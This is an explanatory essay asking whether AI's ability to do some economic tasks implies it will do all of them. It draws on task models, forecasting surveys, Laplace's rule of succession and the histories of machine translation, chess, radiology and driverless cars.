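# Does AI's ability to do some economic tasks mean it will eventually do all of them?

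## What the claim says

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already do some of the work that people are paid to do, and many people infer that AI will eventually do all of it. Whether the inference holds depends on facts about AI and the economy, and on what "all of it" means, since the phrase can be read as a much stronger or weaker claim.

Suppose an AI system can review routine contracts to a standard that a law firm's clients accept. A partner at the firm remembers that no software could do this a few years ago, and concludes that software will eventually also negotiate contracts, advise clients and argue in court. The partner then concludes the same about the work of accountants, nurses and electricians. This reasoning starts from partial competence, the ability of AI to do some economic tasks to the standard a buyer accepts. It ends at general competence, the ability of AI to do every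 economic task that people do.

Some employers have tested how much of their work AI can do. Anson Ho, a senior researcher at the research group Epoch AI, tried to hand over his own tasks. AI failed all of them, and Ho forecast that this would change by the end of the decade. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports a later test, in which AI models were given tasks that Epoch staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded by the standards Epoch expects of human work. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Extrapolating from these two results would suggest that AI will eventually score 100%.

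People seem less inclined to generalize from some tasks to all when the job is their own. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) surveyed US adults and the staff of the AI company Anthropic. Of the US adults, 39% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of US workers expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. Among Anthropic staff, the figures were 91% and "over half".

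### Tasks, jobs and exposure

A task is a unit of work with a recognisable output, such as reviewing a contract. A job is the set of tasks that one worker does for pay, and an occupation is a category of similar jobs, such as "lawyer". Researchers usually get their lists of tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) count 1,016 occupations and 18,796 tasks in O*NET, an average of 18.5 tasks per occupation. They also count 73,308 smaller activities beneath the tasks. Release 25.1 of O*NET had task statements for only 923 of these occupations, which would put the average for an occupation with a task list at about 20.

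"Every task" is not a fixed target, though these numbers make it look like one. According to O*NET's *Task Statements*, each task belongs to exactly one occupation, so similar work in two occupations counts twice. O*NET classes a task as core if it scores at least 67% for relevance and at least 3.0 for average importance, and as supplemental otherwise. A machine that did every core task of an occupation could still leave supplemental tasks for people to do. The list also changes, and release 31.0 has 18,838 tasks, 42 more than Li and colleagues count. It covers the work of existing occupations, so it leaves out tasks that nobody yet does for pay.

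Much of the public argument relies on a different measure, exposure, which is whether AI could technically help with a task or do it, regardless of cost. The best-known estimate is from "GPTs are GPTs" (Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock, 2023), which found that language models could affect at least 10% of tasks for around 80% of US workers, and at least half of tasks for about 19%. The essay *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* quotes the paper's definition, under which a task has direct exposure if access to a language model would cut the time a human needs for it by at least half. A human still does the task under that definition, but faster. So if a job has 80% exposure, AI could speed up or take over much of the work, but the figure doesn't distinguish between them.

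Readers often mistake exposure scores for forecasts of job losses. The same essay gives the example of Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who published a ranking of occupations by exposure. A language model had scored each occupation on how digital its work was, and Karpathy warned on his website against treating the scores as a forecast of which occupations would shrink. People shared the ranking widely on social media as a forecast of job losses anyway.

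Automation is the stronger notion. In partial automation, machines do some steps of a task or job and people do the rest. For example, software flags the unusual clauses in a contract and a lawyer decides what to do about them. Full automation leaves no human work in the task, job or economy. Engineers have long treated automation as a matter of degree (a taxonomy that Endsley and Kaber published in 1999 has ten levels), whereas early economic work mostly treated a task as either automated or not. A fleet of a thousand driverless lorries with one person monitoring them is not fully automated, even though nearly all of the drivers are gone. Li and colleagues argue that firms will often find it cheapest to stop permanently at partial automation, because the last few points of accuracy cost so much.

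### The task model

Economists who study automation mostly work with a model that Li and colleagues trace to Zeira in 1998 and to Autor and co-authors in 2003. Making anything to sell takes a range of tasks. A firm can give each task to labour, meaning people, or to capital, which here means machines, software and the computing power that runs them. It picks whichever is cheaper. For a task *i*, the cost of one unit of output is

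c(i) = min [ w / L(i), r / K(i) ]

where *w* is the hourly wage, *L(i)* is how many units a person produces in an hour, *r* is the hourly price of the machine, and *K(i)* is how many units the machine produces in an hour. If a lawyer costs $100 an hour and reviews two contracts in that time, a review costs $50. If the software costs $10 an hour to run and reviews 20 contracts, a review costs 50 cents, and the firm uses the software. Full automation of the economy means that r/K(i) is smaller than w/L(i) for every task on the list.

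Under this rule, a machine can displace a person even if it works more slowly. Software that took two hours to review each contract would still displace the lawyer, because each review would cost $20. Where a machine cannot do a task at all, K(i) is zero and the cost of using it is infinite, so the model does not treat whether AI *can* do a task as a separate question. Much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers arises because one side is asking about K(i) and the other about the whole comparison. The comparison also changes if human wages fall, which may happen as machines take over more of the work.

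Later versions distinguish four effects of a new technology, according to Li and colleagues' account of this literature. The technology can make workers more productive at the tasks they keep, which raises L(i). It can make existing machines more productive, which raises K(i). It can move tasks from people to machines, which gives K(i) a useful value where it had been zero or close to it. It can also create new tasks, which lengthens the list. Whether AI will do everything therefore depends on both how fast machines take over tasks on the list and how fast the list grows.

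The formula also doesn't specify how the outputs of tasks combine into something a customer will buy. Counting exposed tasks amounts to assuming that the outputs simply add together, so that automating one task doesn't change the value of another. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* calls this assumption almost certainly wrong for most real jobs.

### Different readings of "any task"

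The sentence "AI will be able to do any economic task" contains several claims.

The claim may be about one system or about AI systems together. The collective claim requires only that every task has some machine that can do it, even if each machine does just one thing, like a dishwasher or a tax program. The single-system claim is harder to satisfy because the same machine must be able to do every task. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a single-system definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI with broadly human abilities. Under this definition, one commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues,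 2024), a large survey of AI researchers, instead uses the plural "unaided machines" in its questions.

A speaker may also mean either that AI will be able to do any one task or that it will be able to do all of them at once. Grace and colleagues called a task feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year, if it chose to. Even if all 18,838 tasks in O*NET were feasible in this sense, building systems for all of them could take up to 18,838 laboratory-years if each needed its own project, and the engineers and computing power used for one task would not be available for another. AI could therefore be a long way from doing all tasks even when a laboratory could soon build a system for any one of them. The wait would be much shorter only if one method or system could cover many tasks with little extra work.

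The claim could also mean that AI will be able to do every task, that it will do every task more cheaply than a person, or that it will actually be used for every task. Software that reviews a contract for $500 will not replace a lawyer who charges $50. Even at 50 cents, it may go unused if a regulator forbids it or clients want a lawyer's signature. Grace and colleagues asked about machines that work "better and more cheaply than human workers", and told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI allows the AI to cost up to five times as much as equivalent human labour, so AGI could arrive while people remained cheaper for many of the tasks. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026), a computer scientist at Princeton, puts much of the emphasis on actual use. Narayanan takes seriously the possibility that AI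 will improve itself, but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

"Eventually" also sets no date. The claim that machines could in principle do any task means only that nothing about the tasks rules it out, so a decade of slow progress would hardly count against it, whereas a claim with a date can turn out false. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute polled a panel of experts, who gave a median 80% probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, their median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Believing that general competence is certain eventually requires very different evidence from expecting it by 2039.

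Finally, many definitions of AGI do not require AI to do every task. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". If "most" means more than half, AGI could exist while people were still better at almost half of that work. The charter does not specify whether to count tasks, hours or wages, and the choice would affect which systems qualify. Building AGI in this sense would not settle whether AI will eventually do every task. The remaining work could matter more than its share suggests if the rest of production cannot go ahead without it.

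The weakest reading of the claim is that for each task, taken alone, some possible machine could do it at some price. The strongest is that AI systems will actually do all tasks at once, for less than people would charge, leaving no human work anywhere. A good argument for the weak reading gives little support to the strong one, and people easily mistake one for the other.

### What happened when researchers asked both ways

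The survey by Grace and colleagues unintentionally tested how wording affects forecasts of human-level AI. In the autumn of 2023, they polled 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and asked random subsets one of two questions. The first was when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. The second was when the same would be true of every *occupation*. Both groups were told to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being accepted as a jury member.

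The researchers fitted a probability curve to each respondent's three answers, each of which paired a year with a probability, and then averaged the curves. The average curve reached 50% in 2047 for all tasks and in 2116 for all occupations. It reached 10% at much closer dates, 2027 for all tasks and 2037 for all occupations.

Earlier editions of the survey also showed this gap. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first edition, in which respondents put full automation of occupations 122 years away. The gap was even wider in the 2022 edition. The respondent counts below come from the survey reports and from the methods *FAQ* by AI Impacts, the research group that runs the survey.

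| Survey year | Respondents to the whole survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2138 | about 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

These answers seem inconsistent. If an occupation consists of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so respondents should not have given a later date for occupations than for tasks. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know why the dates differ, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and a request to name an occupation likely to be among the last that machines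 could take over. Thinking about hard cases may have made people more cautious. Some respondents may have pictured physical work when they thought of occupations but not tasks. Others may have answered about adoption despite the instructions.

Some respondents may also have meant what they said, and think of an occupation as more than its list of tasks. Grace and colleagues call the relationship between the two "debatable". The survey cannot settle whether these respondents meant what they said. But because the allocation was random, the two questions are unlikely to have reached different sorts of people, and the wording or order of the questions probably explains most of the difference in answers.

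Smaller changes in how the question was asked also moved the answers. Some respondents gave a probability for each of several fixed years, while others gave a year for each of several fixed probabilities. For machines that can do every task, the 50% point was 34 years away under the first method and 17 years away under the second. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, treats sensitivity to framing as a general weakness of expert surveys, and adds that experts have no track record on AGI that could be used to calibrate their forecasts.

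These dates are now out of date. A later edition, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, reports on a 2024 survey and has "sooner than we thought" in its full title. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is more recent still. Its definition leaves out physical work, requires only 90% of the remaining tasks and allows the AI to cost five times as much as a person. Yet its experts' median year is 2050, later than the 2047 that AI researchers gave in 2023 for AI doing every task at lower cost than people. The panel includes economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists, so the two surveys differ in whom they asked as well as in what they asked. Still, a forecast for "human-level AI" means little without the definition it used.

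### The argument in steps

The partner in the law firm went from contracts to everything in two sentences. Written out, the reasoning needs something like the following premises:

1. AI does some economic tasks to the standard a buyer accepts.
2. Those tasks are representative of the tasks that remain.
3. The skill that AI has shown, or the method that produced it, extends to the remaining tasks.
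4. Work is the sum of separable tasks, so that machines can take them over one at a time.
5. Machines will come to cost less than people at each task.
6. No task needs a human, and new tasks for people do not appear faster than machines can take them over.

Therefore AI will eventually do all economic tasks.

Premise 1 is no longer in serious dispute. Premise 2 is a claim about sampling, that the tasks AI learned first are typical of the rest. Contract review might have come early because it is typical of professional work, or because it consists of text, has millions of past examples and is easy to check. Premise 3 is a claim about causes, that whatever made the software good at contracts will also make it good at nursing. If the early tasks were unusually easy but the training method also works on hard ones, premise 3 can support the conclusion largely without premise 2.

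The premises required depend on how the claim is read. The claim that AI will be *able* to do each task, taken singly, requires only the first three premises and "no task needs a human", at least in the sense that no task is beyond a machine. The claim that firms will hand over the tasks also requires premise 5. The claim that whole jobs and the economy will be fully automated adds premise 4 and the rest of premise 6.

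This list is a reconstruction, and few authors assert every line of it. Grace and colleagues set aside part of premise 6 by telling respondents to ignore the advantages of being human. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI doesn't require premise 5, since it allows for expensive machines. Li and colleagues accept that AI automation will spread as costs fall, but deny that automating the last part of a task will usually be worth the cost. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* rejects premise 4 for most jobs but expresses serious concern about truck drivers, whose work consists mainly of one task.

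An argument with this many steps can be weaker than it seems. Someone who gave each of premises 2 to 6 a 90% chance, and treated them as independent, should give all five together only about a 59% chance. The premises are not fully independent, because a method general enough to make premise 3 true would probably also help lower costs. The 59% is also not the probability that AI will one day do every task, because the conclusion could be true even if a premise is false. For instance, AI might become good enough at AI research to build machines that do the remaining tasks.

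## Reasoning from early success to complete success

AI's ability to do some economic tasks doesn't logically imply that it will do all of them. The law partner's inference therefore has to be inductive, treating the tasks AI already does as evidence about the rest. The strength of that evidence depends largely on premise 2, that these tasks are representative of the ones that remain. Even a poll of a thousand voters is a poor guide to an election if they were all leaving one party's rally, and the tasks AI does now weren't picked at random either.

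### The argument from the brain

People often defend the conclusion with an argument that doesn't depend on what AI has done so far. The brain is a physical system, and a machine can in principle copy what any physical system does, so a machine can in principle do any work a brain can do. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made a similar argument in 1961 (quoted in Muehlhauser 2016). He reasoned that a computer can imitate any other machine, so if the brain is a machine, a computer with enough memory can imitate it exactly.

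Shannon added that the imitation might run far more slowly than the brain, and that somebody would first have to describe the brain's workings in full detail, which nobody could do. Modern AI partly avoids the need for a description, because engineers train a program on examples until its output is good enough instead of writing out how to do the task. Speed still matters, since a machine that took a year to review a contract would cost far more than a lawyer.

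This argument would be just as strong if AI could do no tasks at all. In 1961, when AI could do hardly any, Shannon thought attempts to simulate thought had met with only "qualified success". So the argument supports only the weakest reading of the claim, that some possible machine could do each task at some price.

Even Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who became AI's best-known early critic, granted that the brain is an information-processing device that produces intelligent behaviour. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968), a hostile reply from an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), quotes this concession. Dreyfus denied only that a digital computer could produce such behaviour.

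### The first-step fallacy

Critics of the inductive argument call it the "first-step fallacy", the mistake of assuming that an early success is on a path to complete success. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) credits the idea to Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician and one of the first machine translation researchers. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared the fallacy to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a flight to the moon. The monkey does get closer to the moon, but it can't get there by climbing taller trees.

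Bar-Hillel (1960), who worked in the field himself, surveyed the main research groups in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*. He reported that quick early progress had convinced many of them that they would soon have a working system. He wrote that the problems they had solved were "indeed many but just the simplest ones".

The critics most often target a lecture that Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, gave in November 1957. The published version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), announced that there were now machines "that think, that learn and that create". It forecast that "in a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind, and that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued. Conversable Economist's blog post *1957 when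 machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) notes that the lecture also conceded that computers had so far dealt mainly with well-structured problems, which have clear rules and a clear test of success. So Simon and Newell knew that their examples were of one kind, but still expected success to spread to other kinds.

Simon went further in 1960, forecasting that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". (Writers often date this to 1965, when one of his books reprinted it.) He was forecasting what machines could do, and still expected people to have jobs. Muehlhauser points out that in the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work and face-to-face services, meaning that they would stay relatively better at those tasks. Other researchers were often more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British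 and American computer scientists, which Muehlhauser also reports, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years and 42% thought it would take more than 50.

Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, turned Bar-Hillel's complaint into a general theory. In game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, Dreyfus found the same pattern of dramatic early success followed by unexpected difficulty. The explanation offered was that intelligent activities come in four kinds:

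- simple association, such as looking up words in a dictionary;
- simple formal problems, such as noughts and crosses;
- complex formal problems, such as chess, where a machine cannot check every possibility;
- informal activities, such as understanding ordinary language, where what matters depends on context.

Computers had done well at simple association and simple formal problems, so researchers who believed that all thinking lies on one continuum expected similar success with chess and language. If Dreyfus was right, premise 2 was false, because the tasks computers could already do were different in kind from the remaining tasks.

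In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Mitchell (2021) renewed this criticism in the era of deep learning, in which many-layered neural networks learn from data. Mitchell lists systems that people had called steps towards general AI: the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson, and the language model GPT-3. Like Dreyfus, Mitchell thinks common sense has always been the obstacle to getting from such systems to general AI.

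A fallacious inference can still have a true conclusion, and some early successes do lead to complete success. In 1926 Robert Goddard launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket, which rose about 12 metres, no higher than a monkey can climb. Rockets put people on the moon 43 years later. Height alone would not have distinguished the first rocket from the monkey. The important difference was that engineers could build bigger rockets on the same principle, and a rocket doesn't need anything to climb.

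GPT-3, one of the systems on Mitchell's list, now looks more like a step toward general AI. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas GPT-3 could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its instructions, and later language models do a far wider range of work. Whether that amounts to general skill is a question about premise 3.

Papert objected instead that Dreyfus treated the failure of one method as proof that no method could work. Dreyfus had judged all digital computers by the tiny machines of the 1950s, without asking whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity would do better. In a reversal of the first-step fallacy, Dreyfus inferred from early difficulties that "the boundary is near", which is no safer than inferring from early successes that there is no boundary.

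Dreyfus had a point about the methods of the time. Muehlhauser had expected to find the 1965 report weak but judged its criticisms largely correct. He noted that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant a digital computer programmed in the style of the 1960s. Taken literally, the forecast failed, because the breakthroughs in language came from learned networks that run on digital computers. But it holds up fairly well as a claim about 1960s-style programming, since those breakthroughs did not come from hand-written rules.

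### If tasks came in random order

Suppose an economy has 100 tasks. Engineers try to automate them in random order and succeed with all of the first 90. How likely are they to succeed with the other ten?

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for this kind of problem. Let *p* be the unknown chance that machines can do any given task. Suppose that, before anyone tries a task, every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely, an assumption that statisticians call a uniform prior. After *n* successes in *n* attempts, the probability that the next *m* attempts all succeed is

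P = ∫ pⁿ⁺ᵐ dp / ∫ pⁿ dp = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. With *n* = 90, the probability of success with the next task is 91/92, or about 99%. The probability of success with all ten remaining tasks is 91/101, or about 90%. These are good odds for the believer in full automation, though they leave a one in ten chance that at least one task resists.

The gap between the chance of succeeding at the next task and the chance of succeeding at all the rest is much wider for a longer list. Suppose engineers had tried 100 of the 18,838 tasks in O*NET, drawn at random, and succeeded every time. The rule gives a probability of 101/102, again about 99%, for the next task, but only 101/18,839, or about 0.5%, for all the rest. Under these assumptions, engineers would have to try about 90% of the list, and succeed every time, to be 90% confident of complete success.

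A uniform prior, however, gives zero probability to *p* being exactly 1, and anyone convinced by the argument from the brain would disagree with that. Suppose such a person starts with a 10% probability that machines can do every task and spreads the other 90% evenly as before. After the same 100 successes, the probability that machines can do everything on the list is about 92%. Since the evidence is identical in both calculations, the difference between 0.5% and 92% comes entirely from the priors. Two people can therefore look at the same record of automation, reason correctly, and still disagree about full automation.

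The calculation also assumes that nobody has tried the remaining tasks, but engineers have often tried them and failed. If they have failed at all ten, the record is 90 successes in 100 attempts, and Laplace's rule gives a probability of 91/102, or about 89%, for success on a new task drawn from the same source. The rule doesn't estimate whether or when the ten failures will become successes.

### Why the easiest tasks go first

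Engineers do not automate tasks in random order, and this weakens the inference much more than the choice of prior does. Suppose that machines can do all 100 tasks in one possible world, but can never do the ten hardest in another. If engineers pick tasks at random, the chance of 90 successes in a row in the second world is about 1 in 17 trillion, so such a run would all but prove that they are in the first. If they start with the easiest task and work upwards, they will see 90 successes in a row in both worlds, so the run is no evidence of which world they are in.

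Engineers and firms have good reasons to start with easy tasks, which cost less to automate and pay back sooner. Systems that learn from data do best on tasks with millions of recorded examples, and training works best when a program can check the answer, as it can by running code to see whether it crashes. There are few recorded examples of calming a frightened patient, and no such check. Machines and people also find different tasks easy, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox, so a machine's success at something people find difficult may still be an early success on a task that is easy for machines.

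Counting finished tasks can also make the remaining work look smaller than it is. Bar-Hillel gave an example in an appendix to the 1960 survey, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*. A Russian sentence of twenty words might have tens of thousands of possible English renderings, because many of the words have more than one meaning. A program that cuts these to about eighty has eliminated more than 99% of them and seems nearly finished. But about eighty renderings remain if four words still have three possible meanings each (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81), and the program may have no way to resolve those four words. Bar-Hillel called this an "80% fallacy", borrowing the phrase from earlier linguists. The last 20% of the work would need many times the effort of the first 80%, and a few per cent could never be done.

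Because AI does the easiest tasks first, the number of tasks it has done is almost useless as evidence that it will do all of them. But if machines keep succeeding at tasks that were too hard for them a few years earlier, the limit of what they can do is moving, which is some evidence that it will move further. Sceptics have also repeatedly named things that computers would never do, and computers have gone on to do many of them. These examples are a selected sample too, because people enjoy retelling predictions that failed and have less reason to mention those that haven't.

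### How four forecasts turned out

People made confident forecasts about AI in translation, chess, radiology and driving, and enough time has passed to check them. All four cases are famous partly because a forecast was wrong, so they are not a random sample.

#### Translation

In January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program that translated Russian into English using a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. Hutchins writes in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* that this small experiment raised expectations of high-quality automatic translation in the near future.

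Bar-Hillel replied with a short story in which Little John looks for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." A reader knows that "pen" means a playpen, because toy boxes don't fit inside writing pens. Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable" program could work this out. It would need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, and he dismissed the idea of such an encyclopedia as "utterly chimerical". He concluded that translation could be fully automatic or of high quality, but not both, and recommended that a machine produce a draft and a human editor correct it.

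A poor machine translation could easily waste more time than it saved. Bar-Hillel (1962), in *The Future of Machine Translation*, imagined a page of Russian science with a hundred readers. A human translator might spend two hours on it, and a machine about a minute. If the machine's clumsy version took each reader twelve minutes to read instead of six, using it would save the translator two hours but take the readers ten more hours in total.

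For a long time Bar-Hillel seemed to be right. In 1966, an official US report found no machine translation of general scientific text and no immediate prospect of any, and the government cancelled its funding. Useful free translation for ordinary readers arrived on the web only in the 2000s, about half a century after the demonstration, and quality jumped again when translation systems switched to neural networks around 2016. Language models can now tell the two kinds of pen apart. They could have learned the answer to Bar-Hillel's own example, which is famous and appears in their training data, but they also handle new sentences of the same kind. Training on an enormous amount of text gave them something close enough to the encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel thought it absurd to expect a machine to have.

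In 2026, most of the translated text people read online comes from machines, with no editor involved. For contracts, court documents and literary books, clients still commonly pay a person to translate or to correct a machine's draft. Bar-Hillel was wrong that a program could never produce a high-quality translation on its own, although for some sixty years getting one did require a person.

#### Chess

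In 1957, Simon predicted that a computer would win the world chess championship within ten years. In 1965, Dreyfus reported that no program played even amateur chess, and that one written by Newell, Shaw and Simon had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. Dreyfus then lost to a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, in a game that Papert arranged. According to AGIRecord, a website that scores old AI forecasts, the strongest programs were still well below master level in 1968. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, forty years after Simon's forecast.

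Early progress in chess eventually led to programs that mastered the game, but it did not lead much further. Some early researchers had believed that understanding great chess would mean understanding the core of human thought. Deep Blue won by searching through enormous numbers of possible moves, a method that does not help with tasks such as reviewing a contract. In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Roitblat (2025) draws the general lesson that success at a task does not reveal how a system succeeded. A general method and one that works only for chess can produce the same winning move, so an observer has to look at the method, or at how the system does on other tasks, to tell which one it used.

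In 2026, a free chess program on a phone can beat any human player. Professional players still make a living because spectators want to watch people play.

#### Radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told an audience in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, and the longer deadline passed in 2026.

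Software did become good at reading many kinds of image. In the Swedish MASAI breast screening trial of about 80,000 women, AI support cut the work of reading scans by 44%, and radiologists using it found at least as many cancers as those without it. Yet hospitals kept hiring, and in 2025 US training programmes offered a record number of places in radiology. Hinton told the *New York Times* that year that the original remark had been too broad and had been about analysing images. Hinton still thought it was right about the direction, but not the timing.

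The early results were an example of easiest-first selection. A typical program looked for one condition in one type of scan, after training on thousands of images that doctors had labelled. Programs often did worse on images from a different hospital, and they had few examples of rare diseases to learn from. Radiologists also choose which scans to order, carry out procedures and discuss results with other doctors, which the tests didn't cover. In 2026 many hospitals use AI to flag urgent scans and take measurements, but a radiologist still normally signs the report.

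#### Driving

Driverless cars had an impressive early success. In 2004, no vehicle got further than eight miles in a desert race that the US military organised for driverless vehicles. A year later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. Forecasts for ordinary roads followed, and Mitchell collects several for 2020, none of which came true. *The Guardian* predicted in a 2015 headline that readers would be permanent backseat drivers from 2020, *Business Insider* expected 10 million self-driving cars on the road by then, and in 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million within a year.

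Most miles of driving are uneventful, which made progress on self-driving cars look faster than it was. A car that handles 99.9% of miles without help still needs a person once every thousand miles, or about once a month for a typical American driver. That is useful with someone at the wheel, but a driverless taxi needs another way to handle the remaining 0.1%, which includes roadworks, police officers waving traffic through red lights, and situations the engineers didn't anticipate.

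Driverless taxis arrived, but on a smaller scale than forecast. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, fifteen years after the successful desert race. By 2026 it was selling rides in several US cities, and Chinese companies were running similar services in China. People still do most of the world's paid driving. Waymo adds new areas a few at a time, after mapping and testing them, and keeps staff on hand to advise a car remotely when its software can't handle a situation.

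## Whether skill at some tasks carries over to others

Suppose two companies each sell an AI system that does the same 500 tasks equally well. One system is a collection of 500 separate programs, each built for a single task. The other is a single learner that became able to do all 500 through training on a broad mass of text and exercises. If a customer asks for a 501st task that neither company had thought about, the collection can't do it until somebody builds another program, while the single learner might manage it at the first attempt.

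Both systems can do 500 of the tasks, but their prospects differ, so how a system acquired its skills matters as well as how many it has. The collection's successes are evidence that its engineers can build programs for tasks of that sort. The learner's successes are evidence that its skill carries over to new tasks, but only if it wasn't trained on the tasks it did. If its engineers had trained it directly on 450 of them, only the other 50 would be evidence of this, and they would be weak evidence without a count of the new tasks it failed.

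Premise 3 of the argument for full automation is that the skill AI has shown, or the method that produced it, extends to the remaining tasks. Full automation by the single learner requires its skill to extend, while full automation by the collection requires only that its engineers' method extend.

### Two routes to general competence

In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguished two approaches to AI. In the task-based approach, engineers optimise a system for each task separately. Ngo compared this to electricity, a general technology that people still have to adapt to each use. In the generalisation-based approach, a system learns from some tasks and can then do others with little or no training on them. Ngo's example was GPT-2, an early language model that did well on other language tests after OpenAI trained it only to predict the next word of a text.

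Ngo thought of the two approaches as ends of a spectrum, partly because the boundary between tasks is somewhat arbitrary. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and then played against people, who have different styles. It generalised only if playing itself and playing people count as two tasks rather than one.

Running a company shows why the distinction might matter. A chief executive sets strategy, chooses whom to hire and writes speeches. Doing any of these well depends on the industry, the company's size and culture, its competitors, and how all of this will change over decades. Engineers can't simulate that as they can a board game. They also can't collect enough real examples, because there have been far too few chief executives and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) often takes billions of steps even for much simpler tasks. Ngo expected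 the task-based approach to make a lot of progress where data is plentiful, as in driving and perhaps most of medicine, law and mathematics. Ngo expected success at running a company to come from training AI on other, data-rich tasks until it could plan and learn well enough to pick up the job quickly.

This argument relies on the example of people. Neither evolution nor childhood trained anyone to run a company, yet some people can do it. So skill can carry over to very different tasks in at least one kind of learner, but this doesn't show that any current training method produces such a learner. Ngo considered whether human intelligence needed some special feature of our ancestors' lives, such as a social arms race, and replied that engineers could probably recreate most such features.

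People are also less general than the example suggests. A good surgeon can't fly an airliner without a lot of further training. People share an ability to learn, but it takes a whole workforce of specialists to do every task in the economy. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler also distinguished learning from competence, and argued that AI could reach general competence in the way a workforce does. Many specialised systems would together cover every task, and no single one would have to be general. Drexler called this "comprehensive AI services".

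Drexler pictured tasks as points on a map, with similar tasks close together, and each AI service as a tile that covers some of them. A request goes to the nearest suitable tile. If no tile covers it, a slower service that uses more resources trains a new system to do so. If that fails too, a broader research service looks for new designs, training methods and data. On this view, general intelligence is "an open-ended service able to provide new AI services". In a 2018 talk at the EA Global conference, Drexler said that the comprehensiveness of the services fills the role that generality has in AGI.

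Drexler expected AI systems to specialise. People learn organic chemistry and financial management separately and in parallel because the two have little to do with each other, and he thought the same should be efficient for machines. Specialisation can also appear without anyone planning it. One translation system contained thousands of small networks and a component that sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. During training, the networks came to specialise in different aspects of the text.

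Both routes end with machines that can do every task. Ngo's depends on skill carrying over from one task to another. Drexler's depends on a process for building AI systems that works for every task and becomes cheap enough to repeat thousands of times. If machines took a day to build a service for each of the 18,838 tasks in O*NET, and could build 100 at once, they would finish in a little over six months, even if each service could do only its own task. Weak carry-over would therefore block Ngo's route but only make Drexler's more expensive.

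Drexler's route has a different weakness, because a new service needs data to learn from. Some tasks may remain unautomated because nobody has that data, and they will stay that way unless other automated work happens to produce it. The chief executive's job in Ngo's example is one of these tasks. Drexler generally proposes dividing large tasks among narrower services, but that works here only if running a company can be cleanly divided.

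Since 2019, AI has developed more like the single learner than Drexler expected. One language model can translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. Drexler later accepted that this weakened part of the case against building single general systems. Companies also adapt these models to particular uses with extra training and instructions, so the systems on sale in 2026 combine the two approaches.

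### Benchmark scores that rise together

If skill carries over between tasks in AI models, a model that does well on one benchmark (a standard test) should usually do well on others. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed this pattern in people. Those who scored well on one mental test tended to score well on others, and he proposed that a single factor, *g* for general intelligence, explained why.

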